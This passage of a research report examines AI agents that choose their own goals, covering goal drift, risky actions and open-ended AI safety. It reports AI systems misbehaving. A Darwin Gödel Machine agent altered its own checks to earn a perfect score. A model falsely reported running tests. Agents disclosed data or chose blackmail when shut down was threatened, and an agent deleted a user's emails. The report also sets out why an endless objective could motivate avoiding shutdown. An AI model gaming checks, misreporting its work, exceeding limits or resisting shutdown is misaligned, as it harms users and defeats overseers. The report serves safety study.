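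A companion paper, Luck and d'Inverno's *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), gives a rule for getting from motivations to goals. The agent has a store $B$ of known goals, a set $G$ of current goals and a set $M$ of motivations. A function $E$ assigns a number to how well any new set of goals would serve the motivations. The agent adds the set $S^*$ with the highest number:

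$$G' = G \cup S^*, \qquad E(M, G, S^*) \ge E(M, G, S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq B$$

Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. With invented numbers, attaching a tyre might score 4 at any time, while recharging scores 1 on a full battery and 9 on a low one. The robot therefore attaches tyres until its power runs low and then recharges. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its surroundings, without anyone imposing them.

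Yet they define the robot's "achievement" as fixing tyres onto cars on a production line, which is what a factory owner would want. Their chain ends at the robot only because they do not ask where its motivations came from. The rule is also undemanding because the agent only has to choose from goals it already knows. The CURIOUS robot arm, whose engineers defined all its modules, could satisfy it as easily as a language model that invents new tasks.

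Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation, so an agent is autonomous from something, such as outside stimuli or other agents. He distinguishes executive autonomy, roughly freedom in how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. An agent with motivational autonomy may still take on someone else's goal, but according to *Autonomy*, a paper that draws on Castelfranchi's work, it does so to further its own ends. For example, a plumber who mends a stranger's sink to earn a living pursues the customer's goal for her own reasons. Unlike Castelfranchi, Luck and d'Inverno hold that autonomy is absolute, so an agent either has it or does not.

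Castelfranchi's version suits language-model agents better because it lets an agent's autonomy vary by person and by decision. Voyager is autonomous from the player who starts it in choosing its next task, because nobody asks the player, but it isn't autonomous from Wang and colleagues in whether to build or explore, because they settled that in the prompt. They did not define "interesting", so GPT-4 depended on its training at OpenAI to interpret the word. Castelfranchi's condition for adopting goals also raises the question of whether the objective served ends of GPT-4's own, but Voyager's behaviour can be explained by GPT-4 simply answering the prompt.

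### Human goals also come from outside

If an outside origin were enough to make a goal instructed, people would have no goals of their own. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy, ethical*, upbringing, culture and other factors beyond people's control unavoidably shape even the higher-order values by which they judge their own desires.

One reply is that whether a goal is intrinsic depends on whether it relies on something outside the agent now, not on where it came from. Suppose parents make their daughter learn the piano, and at forty she still plays every evening although nobody has asked her to for decades. Her goal came from outside, but no outside instruction keeps it going. Voyager is different because GPT-4 is given the objective again each time it chooses a task. If someone replaces the objective between two tasks, GPT-4's weights contain no trace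 of the old one.

Goals that come from people can also differ in whether they still depend on instructions. If a developer trains a model to collect coins in every game, whatever the prompt says, that goal comes from a person just as a written instruction does, but a new instruction will not remove it. The coin goal is therefore intrinsic in the sense that matters in arguments about AI risk, even though the model did not choose it.

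A goal's origin still matters for some purposes. People judge a man who was brainwashed into a view differently from one who reached it by himself, even if both now hold it equally firmly, and the encyclopedia lists outside manipulation and social conditioning among the things that can interfere with critical reflection. These differences affect blame and how much respect a person's choice deserves. But if you want to predict what an agent will do after someone edits its prompt, its past matters only through its lasting effects on the agent.

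### Where the selection criterion sits

The question of who owns a goal then becomes the more practical question of what someone would have to change to get a different one. The answer depends on which of three main places the selection criterion is in.

The criteria a model uses to choose its own goals can be in its prompt, as Voyager's eight rules are. Editing them affects the model's choice the next time it picks a task. Here, the prompt includes the agent's history and stored notes.

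The instruction can sit in ordinary code outside the model, usually in a reward. CURIOUS picks its modules with a formula for learning progress, and Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for puzzles that the solver sometimes fails. Editing CURIOUS's formula changes which module it picks next. Editing Absolute Zero's reward affects only later training and does not undo the old reward's changes to the weights.

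Finally, the criterion can be encoded in the model's weights, like whatever made GPT-4 treat one Minecraft task as more interesting than another. A developer can remove it only by training the model further or using a different model. An instruction may override it, but it can return when the instruction is removed.

The same priority can come from the model in one system and from the prompt in another. GPT-4 did well in Voyager without a rule about making a crafting table early, whereas Smyth and Suglia had to write that priority into GPT-4o's prompt.

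Training can also turn an instructed criterion into an intrinsic one. Before self-play began, the Absolute Zero model wrote hard puzzles because the instructions asked for them. Each update then made it more likely to write the kinds of puzzle that had earned high rewards. If researchers switched off the reward after training and deleted every request for difficulty from the prompt, any remaining preference for such puzzles would be intrinsic. Zhao and colleagues do not report trying this.

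The line between instructed and intrinsic goals moves, and can do so within a single system's life. It looks blurred when applied to a whole task. The copper sword task, for example, probably came partly from the prompt's rule about better materials and partly from an association between swords and metals in GPT-4's weights, so calling it either instructed or intrinsic would leave out part of the explanation. But each part of the criterion is in a specific place, such as the prompt or the weights, and changing what is there would show what that part contributes.

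### Four tests

Nobody can yet read a model's preferences directly from its weights, so the evidence has to come from behaviour. The four tests below are this report's own proposal, not an established method.

1. **Change the objective.** If the chosen goals change to match the new objective, they depend on the instruction. If they stay the same, something else is producing them.
2. **Remove the objective.** A goal that persists without any objective is a candidate for an intrinsic one. The agent should start with an empty history, because an old goal can survive in the record of past actions.
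3. **Change the setting.** A goal that returns in unrelated surroundings, under prompts that do not hint at it, probably comes from the weights.
4. **Tell the agent to stop.** If it understands the instruction, is able to follow it and still continues, the goal has a hold on the agent that the current prompt cannot break.

No single result shows whether a self-chosen goal is instructed or intrinsic. A goal may recur because two prompts contain the same hint, and an agent may fail to stop because it is incompetent. In the table, "untested" means that no experiment discussed so far gives a result.

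| System | Does the goal change with the objective? | Does it persist without one? | Does it recur in other settings? | Does the agent give it up when told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Yes. A building objective led to building tasks, though the model, input and rules also changed | Untested | Partly. Runs in different landscapes all led to iron armour, but under the same prompt | Untested |
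| Absolute Zero | Partly. When the researchers required programs that used earlier ones, the model wrote them, often without adding anything | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| The AI Scientist | Probably. A changed prompt steered the second batch of ideas towards applied fields | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Szeider's agents | Untested | Partly. They had no task, but the prompt still told them to explore | Mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 studied itself here and merely summarised files in the office folders, while OpenAI's models favoured organised projects both here and in the AI Village | Untested here. In the AI Village, GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals for weeks |

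Nine of the sixteen cells have no result. This is understandable, because the researchers who built Voyager, Absolute Zero and The AI Scientist wanted to know whether the systems worked, and removing the objective would have looked like breaking them. The limited evidence for those three systems is mostly about changes to the prompt, and it suggests that the prompt strongly influences what they pursue.

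Szeider's agents are the best candidates for having goals that come from the weights, because OpenAI's models chose projects so consistently. But Claude Sonnet 4's change of behaviour shows that such consistency can easily disappear in a new setting. Absolute Zero would be the most informative system to test further, because its training changes the part of the model that proposes tasks. The stop test would be easy to run on any of the four. A researcher could let the agent choose a goal, tell it halfway through to drop the goal, and record what it does next and whether it returns to the goal later.

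### Can an assigned goal become a lasting one?

An agent might also be instructed to pursue a goal and keep it after the instruction has lapsed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call one form of this "intrinsification", in which something wanted as a means becomes wanted for its own sake. A person saving money for a journey, for example, might end up caring only about the savings. They consider this feasible in AI systems because certain conditions may often be present when a system achieves its goals, but they describe their discussion as speculative.

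In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues looked for early signs of goal drift. A model plays a portfolio manager whose goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The system prompt tells it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and to switch back once the fund reaches a certain size. The researchers fixed the length of the profit phase in advance, from 2 to 64 time steps, then observed the agent for 10 more.

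They scored two kinds of drift from 0 to 1. The first is the share of the budget that a baseline agent with no profit phase invests in low-emission stocks, minus the tested agent's share. If the baseline invests 80% and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. The second measures how many of the old profitable stocks the agent fails to sell.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs. Its one large failure was not selling the old ones, with a score of 0.72 after 64 steps of pursuing profit under added pressure from news articles and emails to continue.

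To find the cause, Arike and colleagues emptied the agent's message history at the end of the profit phase but left its stocks and system prompt in place. Longer profit phases then no longer led to more drift. The old goal had therefore persisted through the record of the agent's past actions, which the agent tended to continue. The models were not being trained, so their weights could not have changed. By the definitions used here, the experiment produced an instructed goal that persisted after the instruction ended, not an intrinsic one. Arike and colleagues list the absence of intrinsic goals among the limits of their study. They also cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to.

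Another part of the study may have detected leanings that the models acquired in training. When the researchers used only outside pressure and a weakly worded prompt, agents told to maximise profit drifted towards low emissions with scores of 0.51 to 0.93, while agents told to minimise emissions drifted towards profit with scores of only 0.25 to 0.37. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether the models preferred the greener choice or the messages pushing that way were more persuasive. They also found that pressure worked better when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train assistants to show, than when a message bluntly demanded a change.

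In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Only GPT-4o mini showed more than slight fluctuations over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from profit towards low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. Other models often identified the right goal but pursued it ineffectively, for instance by buying the right stocks with new money while keeping the wrong ones.

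Another of their experiments is close to the test of changing the objective. A model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without a message announcing the change, and let the model continue for 10 steps. They counted it as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

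Menon and colleagues suggest that these models either did not register the edit or abandoned the new goal because of the history. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched, so an oversight is a more likely explanation than attachment to profit. An experimenter who saw only the standard version, which did not switch, could easily have mistaken an old instruction for an intrinsic goal.

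For intrinsification to occur in the weights, a means would have to regularly precede success during training. The grid-map agent that was still drawn to a useless key after researchers had removed the locked door fits this idea better than the trading agents do. If its training did associate keys with progress, getting a key had partly become a goal in itself. The same could happen in systems that train on tasks they propose themselves, because their weights change with every round of practice.

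### Risky choices under harmless instructions

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) use "intrinsic" in yet another way, to describe misbehaviour that occurs although the situation contains no malicious request and the agent is working properly. In one of their examples, an AI system that summarises patient records for a busy hospital sends them to an outside service because that would be faster, although nobody asked it to and nothing was broken.

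To measure how often this happens, they had language models write office and workplace scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a role, a problem to solve, tools to use, at least one safe solution, and some fact that might tempt it towards a risky one. They generated 2,500 candidates and kept 1,396 after automatic checks. A separate model, GPT-4o, read what each of 21 agents did and judged whether it had taken the risky action. In a sample of 60 cases, people agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 95% of the time.

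The agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for Qwen3 1.7B. The rate was 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data and 0.3% for blackmail. Agents took the risky action in 26.0% of scenarios that tempted them to take a shortcut and 15.8% of those in which they faced being shut down. These rates do not apply to ordinary office work, because every scenario contained a temptation.

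Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the agents' internal decisions, and some of their results support that. Changing the randomness of GPT-4.1's output barely affected the rate of risky actions, which stayed between 18.5% and 20.5%. Other results point to the prompt. The same model took the risky action in 25.75% of cases when its instructions described it as tolerant of risk and in 17% when they described it as averse to risk. Each figure is based on 400 scenarios, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 2.5-point gap between a setting described as real and one described as simulated could well be. Adding an instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable actions cut the rate only from 20% to 17%, because it prevented risky actions in about 8% of all cases but introduced new ones in 5%.

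The agents could have behaved this way without having goals of their own. In 16 of the 20 failures the researchers read, the agent had recognised the competing values and put efficiency or convenience above safety. An agent too focused on its assigned task would do the same. The weights seem to contribute a habit of trading off one consideration against another, which would also affect the tasks an agent proposes when nobody gives it one. If the risky outcome were a goal of the agents' own, they would be expected to seek it even with no task to finish, but the experiment did not test this.

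### Goals proposed for someone else

Many of the systems described so far propose goals that another agent pursues. Gemini named block arrangements for a robot arm to build, and Absolute Zero's proposer writes puzzles for its solver. In the study that tested research ideas by having people carry them out, some researchers worked on an idea that a language model had written. Such a goal is fully instructed for whoever receives it, because another program or a person told them to pursue it, yet no human specified it. Inspecting only the receiving agent would reveal nothing unusual, because that agent is following instructions.

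Whether an agent is following instructions is therefore a separate question from whether somebody wanted the result, though people tend to assume the two go together. In a less obvious case from the trading experiments, Qwen3-235B took over GPT-4o mini's drifted portfolio and kept moving it towards low emissions. This goal contradicted the system prompt, and nobody had given it to Qwen3-235B as a goal, but the earlier agent's actions had the same effect as an instruction.

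Luck and d'Inverno's account of how goals pass from one agent to another helps to identify a goal's author. Something without motivations takes on a goal simply by being put to use. A cup used as a paperweight, for example, becomes a container for coffee when someone fills it. An autonomous agent adopts a goal only if the goal serves its own motivations. The robot arm is like the cup. The researchers who carried out a model's idea were autonomous and presumably adopted it for reasons such as pay or curiosity, so it became their project as well as the model's suggestion.

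In this framework only an agent with motivations can generate a goal, so who authored the goals depends on whether the proposer has motivations. If Gemini has none, the people who wrote its prompt authored every tower it proposed, including those that never occurred to them. If its learned preferences count as motivations, Gemini authored the towers and the researchers authored the brief. The second description is more informative because it explains why Gemini kept proposing towers and never a pyramid, but it does not make Gemini responsible for anything.

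In ordinary life too, a person can be responsible for something without being its author. If a homeowner hires a painter to cover a wall with any picture he likes, the picture is his work, but she would have to answer to her neighbour if the wall turned out to be the neighbour's. Van Lier and colleagues explain that people can hold an agent accountable if it can tell right from wrong and choose to follow moral standards. They doubt that anyone can realistically build such a machine, partly because it might need something like consciousness. If they are right, an AI system, unlike the painter, cannot share the blame for a goal it proposes, and responsibility has to fall on people, possibly on several of them.

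A person who reads and approves a particular proposal has the clearest responsibility, because they knew the goal and could have refused it. The AI Scientist's developers were in this position when they picked three ideas out of about forty. Someone who carries out a goal set by an AI is in a similar position if they understand it well enough to object.

In a system such as Absolute Zero, the software passes every valid puzzle straight to the solver without a person reading it. Its designers can then answer only for the range of goals it allows, which they set through the prompt, the reward and the banned modules. Van Lier and colleagues compare the designers of open-ended robots to the builders of a playground, who can't prevent every fall but can limit its height and soften the ground. They argue that the remaining risks should be limited, justified and open to reassessment. A designer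 could meet those conditions without knowing any particular goal in advance, as long as someone had decided how much harm the worst permitted goal could do.

The more agents a goal passes through, the harder it is to find the person who made the decision. One agent may propose a goal, a second may divide it into parts, and a third may act on one part after receiving a short instruction that mentions neither the original objective nor its source. The third agent's log would show an ordinary request. To work out who is responsible for the action, an investigator would need a record kept with each goal that shows which system proposed it, under what objective, and whether a person approved it.

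## What can go wrong when an AI chooses the goals, and what limits it?

If no one checks each goal before an agent pursues it, people control the agent mainly by limiting the range of goals it may choose. A narrow range is easier to check, but it leaves less room for the discoveries that make such a system worth building. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines this conflict in open-ended search, meaning any process that keeps inventing new things, whether by simulated evolution or by training neural networks.

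### Creativity against control

In ordinary machine learning, a developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search nobody can specify the result in advance, so the developer sets up conditions that might produce it. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of objective, and something can be lost between one level and the next:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
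- The explicit incentives are the pressures that the algorithm actually applies.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves.

Their main example is biological evolution. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, but people pursue substitutes such as food and sex, which helped their ancestors do both. These substitutes can fail when the environment changes. Hunger once kept people alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. In Absolute Zero, the model that trains on its own Python puzzles, the ideal objective is a better reasoner and the explicit incentive is a reward for puzzles the solver sometimes fails. The agent incentives would be whatever preferences training left in the weights, and the researchers did not test for those.

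Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate how control can limit creativity by imagining two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the topics and restricts what scientists share, which probably slows them down. The comparison makes a conflict between control and creativity plausible, but it does not measure how much a given amount of control reduces creativity.

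Their real examples include successes and failures. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, so it is possible to steer the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to raise honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring how controllable a system is by running it for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random choices, and seeing how far they diverge. None of the language-model systems described so far went through exactly this test, but their repeated runs were rather alike. Voyager's three runs all ended in iron armour, and Gemini kept proposing towers for its robot arm. So far, too little creativity has been more of a problem in these systems than too much, but such short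 runs are poor evidence about long ones.

### A list of risks

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety research has to come before the deployment of open-ended agents, and they list seven risks.

| Risk | How it would arise | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | The system keeps producing new things, so its past output is a poor guide | An assistant that deleted a user's emails |
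| Weak control | Guidance that suited an early stage may not suit later skills and surroundings | None |
| Misalignment | Designers build their values into a process, which may develop drives of its own | People crave sugar, which once helped them survive |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so nobody can easily repeat or explain a result | Breeding recognisable pictures from random ones |
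| Wasted resources | Nobody knows when a useful result will appear | A search for a better way to pack boxes, which took about a million steps |
| Social harm | Results arrive faster than people can judge or regulate them | The upheaval of the Industrial Revolution |
| Trade-offs | Speed, novelty and safety cannot all be at their highest | A store of add-ons for AI assistants that outgrew its security |

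Behind several of these risks is the idea that a safety check can go out of date. Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of a future product $A_{t'}$ as

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\,]$$

where $h$ measures harm and $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by time $t$. The product counts as safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. The check fails if one product passes and a later one exceeds the threshold. For example, an inspector might approve a household robot after a month in which it proposed only tasks with cups and cloths, before it reached the drawer with the knives.

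In the formula, the observer at time $t$ already estimates the later risk as too high, and could stop the system. The formula does not cover the worse case, where the estimate for the later product is also wrongly low.

Unpredictable output is also not necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but all of them were legal in Go. An observer who cannot predict what a system will produce next may still know the limits of what it can do. The risk that Sheth and colleagues describe is therefore greatest where those limits are loose or the system can act on the outside world.

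Their claim about trade-offs is the hardest to accept as stated. They call the conflict between speed, novelty and safety structural, meaning that a gain in any two must reduce the third. Their evidence is the assistant software OpenClaw. They cite reports that it gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, that its collection of add-on skills passed 5,400, and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This shows that the collection grew faster than anyone secured it, but not that a better-designed collection would have had to grow more slowly. Their practical advice does not require the trade-off to be this strict. They ask developers to decide openly how much novelty to allow, with more in games and less in medicine.

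Hughes and colleagues derive similar problems from their definition of open-endedness, which requires that an observer can keep learning from what a system produces. If the products become too complex for people to understand, the system stops being open-ended for them. People also can no longer supervise it, because they don't know what they are approving. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness both depend on people understanding what the system produces, and that people should not try to build a system without this safeguard.

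The argument is strongest for scientific explanations, which are of little use to someone who cannot follow them. It is weaker for products such as drugs, which a company might sell even if nobody understands how they work. Wanting useful results would therefore not always lead developers to keep a system understandable.

Even people who understand what an open-ended system produces may find the system hard to steer. Hughes and colleagues point out that many such systems have no well-defined objective to edit, and that a system free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. They want systems that people can direct and that also bring unexpected results to people's attention. They say that doing this while keeping the systems open-ended is an unsolved problem.

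### How a self-chosen goal goes wrong

First, a proposer can earn its reward without producing the learning the reward is meant to encourage. Designers cannot measure in advance how much a task will teach, so they reward something easier to measure, such as difficulty, and a task can score well on that without teaching much. Absolute Zero's model was supposed to write more complex programs, but it wrote ones that merely called old programs. In language self-play, a proposer rewarded when the solver answered badly could gain by making impossible requests.

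The same thing can happen when a system proposes changes to itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves agents for writing software. The program keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it selects an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines the records of its own attempts at programming tests and proposes a new feature for itself. The program gives the agent this proposal as its next task, and the agent rewrites its own code. The underlying language model does not change. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first.

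In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different aim, to stop agents from inventing records of tools they had not used. One agent altered its own limits or checks and earned a perfect score of 2 without solving the problem. The second-best agent scored 1.67 and had partly solved it, so picking the winner by score alone would have meant choosing the wrong agent. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of a similar case, in which an assistant changed its own standing instructions.

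A second failure starts when a system falsely records that it has completed a task. The record enters its memory, which becomes part of the prompt for the next task. Voyager's checker could make this mistake, but Zhang and colleagues wanted to prevent a more striking problem, invented records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working with a very long input, wrote that it had run six tests and that all had passed, when it had run none.

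In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment, tests determine an agent's score, so falsely claiming success does not raise it. But agents also read their old records when they propose their next feature, and a false claim there could mislead them. Zhang and colleagues do not examine whether this happened. The clearest case of a false belief shaping later goals comes from the AI Village, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's stored notes about supposed computer faults probably led it to catalogue such faults in its free week.

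An objective with no end point can also cause trouble. An agent that has to obtain ten items finishes when it has them, but one that has to discover as many things as possible continues until someone stops it or it runs out of money, time or tasks. People ended the experiments in which language models pursued such objectives.

The closest documented accident involved a failure to stop an agent, though the agent's task did have an end. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that was working through a user's inbox, with instructions to ask for confirmation before acting. When its history grew too long, the software condensed the history and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. An agent with an endless objective would be more exposed to this kind of failure, because the longer it runs, the more often its software has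 to condense its history.

The last failure is a task that no person foresaw or can check. Unforeseen tasks are normal, since the purpose is to get tasks that nobody wrote, and they do harm only if nobody catches a bad one in time. Checking can fail even after the work is done. Workshop reviewers, for example, could not have found the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's paper without inspecting its code. Sheth and colleagues worry about the more serious possibility that a system making scientific discoveries could find one that enables a biological weapon, but they cite no instance.

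### Would an endless objective lead to a search for power?

In the best-known story about AI risk, as Ecoffet and colleagues retell it, a superintelligent system has the endless goal of making as many paperclips as possible and takes over the planet's resources to do so. The story relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability and its goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have a trivial goal.

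The goal "discover as much as possible" has the same form. More computers and more time would probably lead to more discoveries, and a shutdown would prevent any further ones. An agent that planned ahead to maximise its total would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever it was trying to discover. If its target were ten discoveries, most of that reason would disappear after the tenth.

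The argument requires an agent that has an endless objective, treats the total as its own aim, plans over a long period, and has some means of getting resources. Voyager meets only the first condition. GPT-4 receives the objective as part of a request for one small task, and separate software decides whether to send another request. Within Minecraft, the agent cannot buy computers or disable an off switch. In Absolute Zero, the reward does change the weights, but it depends on one puzzle at a time, so training gives the model no reason to prefer a longer run.

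The Darwin Gödel Machine comes a little closer because it selects agents over many generations. An agent enters the archive only if it can still edit code, and agents with high scores get more descendants. These rules resemble natural selection for survival and reproduction, and over a long enough run they could in principle favour agents that secure their own continuation. There was no sign of this in Zhang and colleagues' 80 rounds, which used a fixed language model.

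Ecoffet and colleagues also think the paperclip story fits open-ended systems poorly because it assumes a system that sticks to the objective it was given, while open-ended search often produces agents that do not. People learned to question the drives evolution gave them, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that most of what people value, including justice and art, came from this questioning. They suggest that it might even be desirable for an artificial agent to outgrow its explicit incentives.

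An agent that abandons a bad objective will not necessarily adopt a better one. The concern is then that it will pursue aims nobody chose, rather than that it will follow an instruction too literally. If an agent came to value discovery for its own sake, through the "intrinsification" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, deleting the objective from its prompt would not remove the motive.

Closed environments limit the harm that some of these systems can do, but others act in the real world. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues wrote that the most advanced open-ended systems operated in narrow simulations. That description fits Voyager and also Absolute Zero, whose model could only write a puzzle after its "uh-oh moment". But by 2024 robots had already been choosing their own tasks in Google's offices, and assistants such as OpenClaw now work on real email accounts.

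An endless objective also conflicts with a closed environment, which eventually runs out of new things. Hughes and colleagues expect that AdA's training would need a richer world and a more capable agent to keep producing novelty. Developers who want more discoveries therefore have a reason to open the environment, even if the agent has no goal of leaving it.

Another reply is that the runs are short. Ten cycles or 160 rounds leave little time for an investment in resources to pay off. This is a good reason not to worry about those runs, but it also means we can learn little from them about what would happen in a run of several months.

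The final reply is that nobody has observed self-directed agents seeking power in these experiments. The AI Village offers some support, since its agents had internet access and the published account of their free week describes no attempt to gain computing power or avoid shutdown. But eight agents in one week are weak evidence. In *The Shadow Self*, the threat of shutdown led to risky actions less often than the temptation of a shortcut did, but those agents were working on assigned tasks, so the result applies only indirectly. The evidence is thin on both sides, and Sheth and colleagues, who want precautions now, acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

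### Rules for robots that choose their own tasks

The most direct limit is to reject bad tasks before an agent attempts them. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested this on real robots. Over seven months, 53 wheeled, one-armed robots recorded about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings where people were also working, to gather varied data for training other robots.

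Each robot chose its tasks in several steps:

1. It drove to a place with objects nearby, and a model that accepts images described the scene.
2. A language model wrote a list of possible tasks, following a set of written rules that the researchers called a robot constitution.
3. A second request gave the language model the same rules and a description of the available ways to carry out a task. For each task, the model chose one of these ways or gave a reason for rejecting the task.
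4. The software picked one of the accepted tasks at random. Then a person operated the arm remotely, or one of two programs did.

Some rules adapted the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people. Others discouraged contact with people, animals, sharp objects and electrical equipment. A third group described the limits of the robot's body, so that it would not try to lift heavy things or do jobs that need two arms.

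In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, Ahn and colleagues judged 228 (88%) to be safe and feasible. After filtering, 214 tasks remained, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable. The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and missed the other 14. It must also have rejected 28 acceptable ones, since it removed 45 tasks in all.

All 14 missed tasks came when the model was asked for tasks that a person would carry out remotely. To get more varied data, Ahn and colleagues had told it to avoid simple jobs such as picking something up and putting it down, and they blame that instruction for the misses. The result is a small, measured example of the conflict between creativity and control. The human operators rejected all 14 tasks.

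The researchers also set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people, and varied the instructions for proposing tasks.

| Instructions for proposing tasks | Acceptable before the filter | Acceptable after a filter with the rules | Unsuitable tasks the filter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately unsafe | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 | 34 of 36 |
| No rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 | 35 of 41 |
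| Rules included | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 15 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 26 of 39, the same proportion, but its other counts imply 10 of 15.)

A filter without the rules caught only 4, 12 and 2 of the unsuitable tasks, so a second look by the same model achieved little without the written rules. But the filter with the rules caught a smaller share as the proposals improved, falling from 94% to 67%. This is probably because obviously dangerous tasks are easy to reject, while a task that gets past the rules once may do so again when the same model applies them. Even with the rules at both steps, one task in six was unsuitable in these difficult scenes. "Unsuitable" includes tasks the robot could not do, so the share of dangerous tasks was probably lower.

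Ahn and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot guarantee safety and that people still need to supervise the robots. One person watched three to five moving robots or up to eight stationary ones. The robots had conventional safety controls that did not depend on a language model.

A hand-written list of rules for robots will miss unusual situations. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules instead. Given a photograph of an ordinary office or home, one model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and another edits the picture to include it. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The software combines many such rules into a constitution, which it can amend to allow for exceptions.

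To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model whether each instruction was undesirable and compared its answers with the preferred ones, many of which came from human votes. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. With the best constitution, agreement reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules, but the model still answered wrongly about one time in six. The same process produced the test questions and the rules, so the rules may work better on this test than in an actual kitchen.

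The judgement is difficult because it depends on context. Using a chainsaw on a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, very prescriptive constitution held up better when the underlying model was compromised, while a short one relied more on the model being well aligned.

One of their test questions, a version of the paperclip story, asks whether a superintelligent AI with robot bodies should take over the world's economy to make paperclips or produce them using reasonable resources. Picking the second answer shows that a model can identify the response people want, but a written test cannot settle whether it would act that way with an endless objective of its own.

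### Approval, budgets and closed environments

Human approval worked well in AutoRT's sample because the operators could see the scene and had to move the arm themselves. Approving a research question is harder. The AI Scientist's developers could tell in advance which ideas fitted a workshop, but not whether the experiments would be sound. They submitted only papers they had selected, so we can't tell from the experiment how much their selection helped. The email accident shows that a requirement to ask for approval can disappear along with other old text if it exists only as text in the agent's memory.

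Budgets and stopping rules limit the resources a system can use on a bad goal, as Voyager's limit on attempts did with impossible tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a strict time limit for each execution, but a whole run on the main test still took about two weeks. Such limits don't test whether a goal is good, and they may not prevent a harmful action that takes only a few seconds.

Sheth and colleagues suggest another kind of budget, a limit on how much each product may differ from the last, so that human reviewers can keep up. POET, the program that invents obstacle courses, already changes its courses in small steps, and Hughes and colleagues say this makes the courses understandable to an observer. But small steps add up, and a reviewer might approve a hundred changes one by one and end with a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

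Zhang and colleagues took several precautions with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from affecting the host computer, and limited its network access. Agents could change only their own code and the software for evaluating it. The archive preserved every version so that people could trace and undo changes. The researchers also monitored the agents' performance and code, and did not use any agent on real projects.

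Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour. This is their own account, and they made no comparison with a run that lacked the safeguards, so nobody can tell which safeguards mattered. The agents also ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger models might behave differently. The researchers describe human oversight as one of the safeguards. People could review what had happened and intervene, but the system tested each change without a person's involvement or prior approval.

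As a precaution in the side experiment on invented tool records, Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agents. Agents that could see the functions more often raised their scores without solving the problem, though the paper gives no figures. Hiding the functions made this less common but did not prevent it, since the agent that got the perfect score could not see them.

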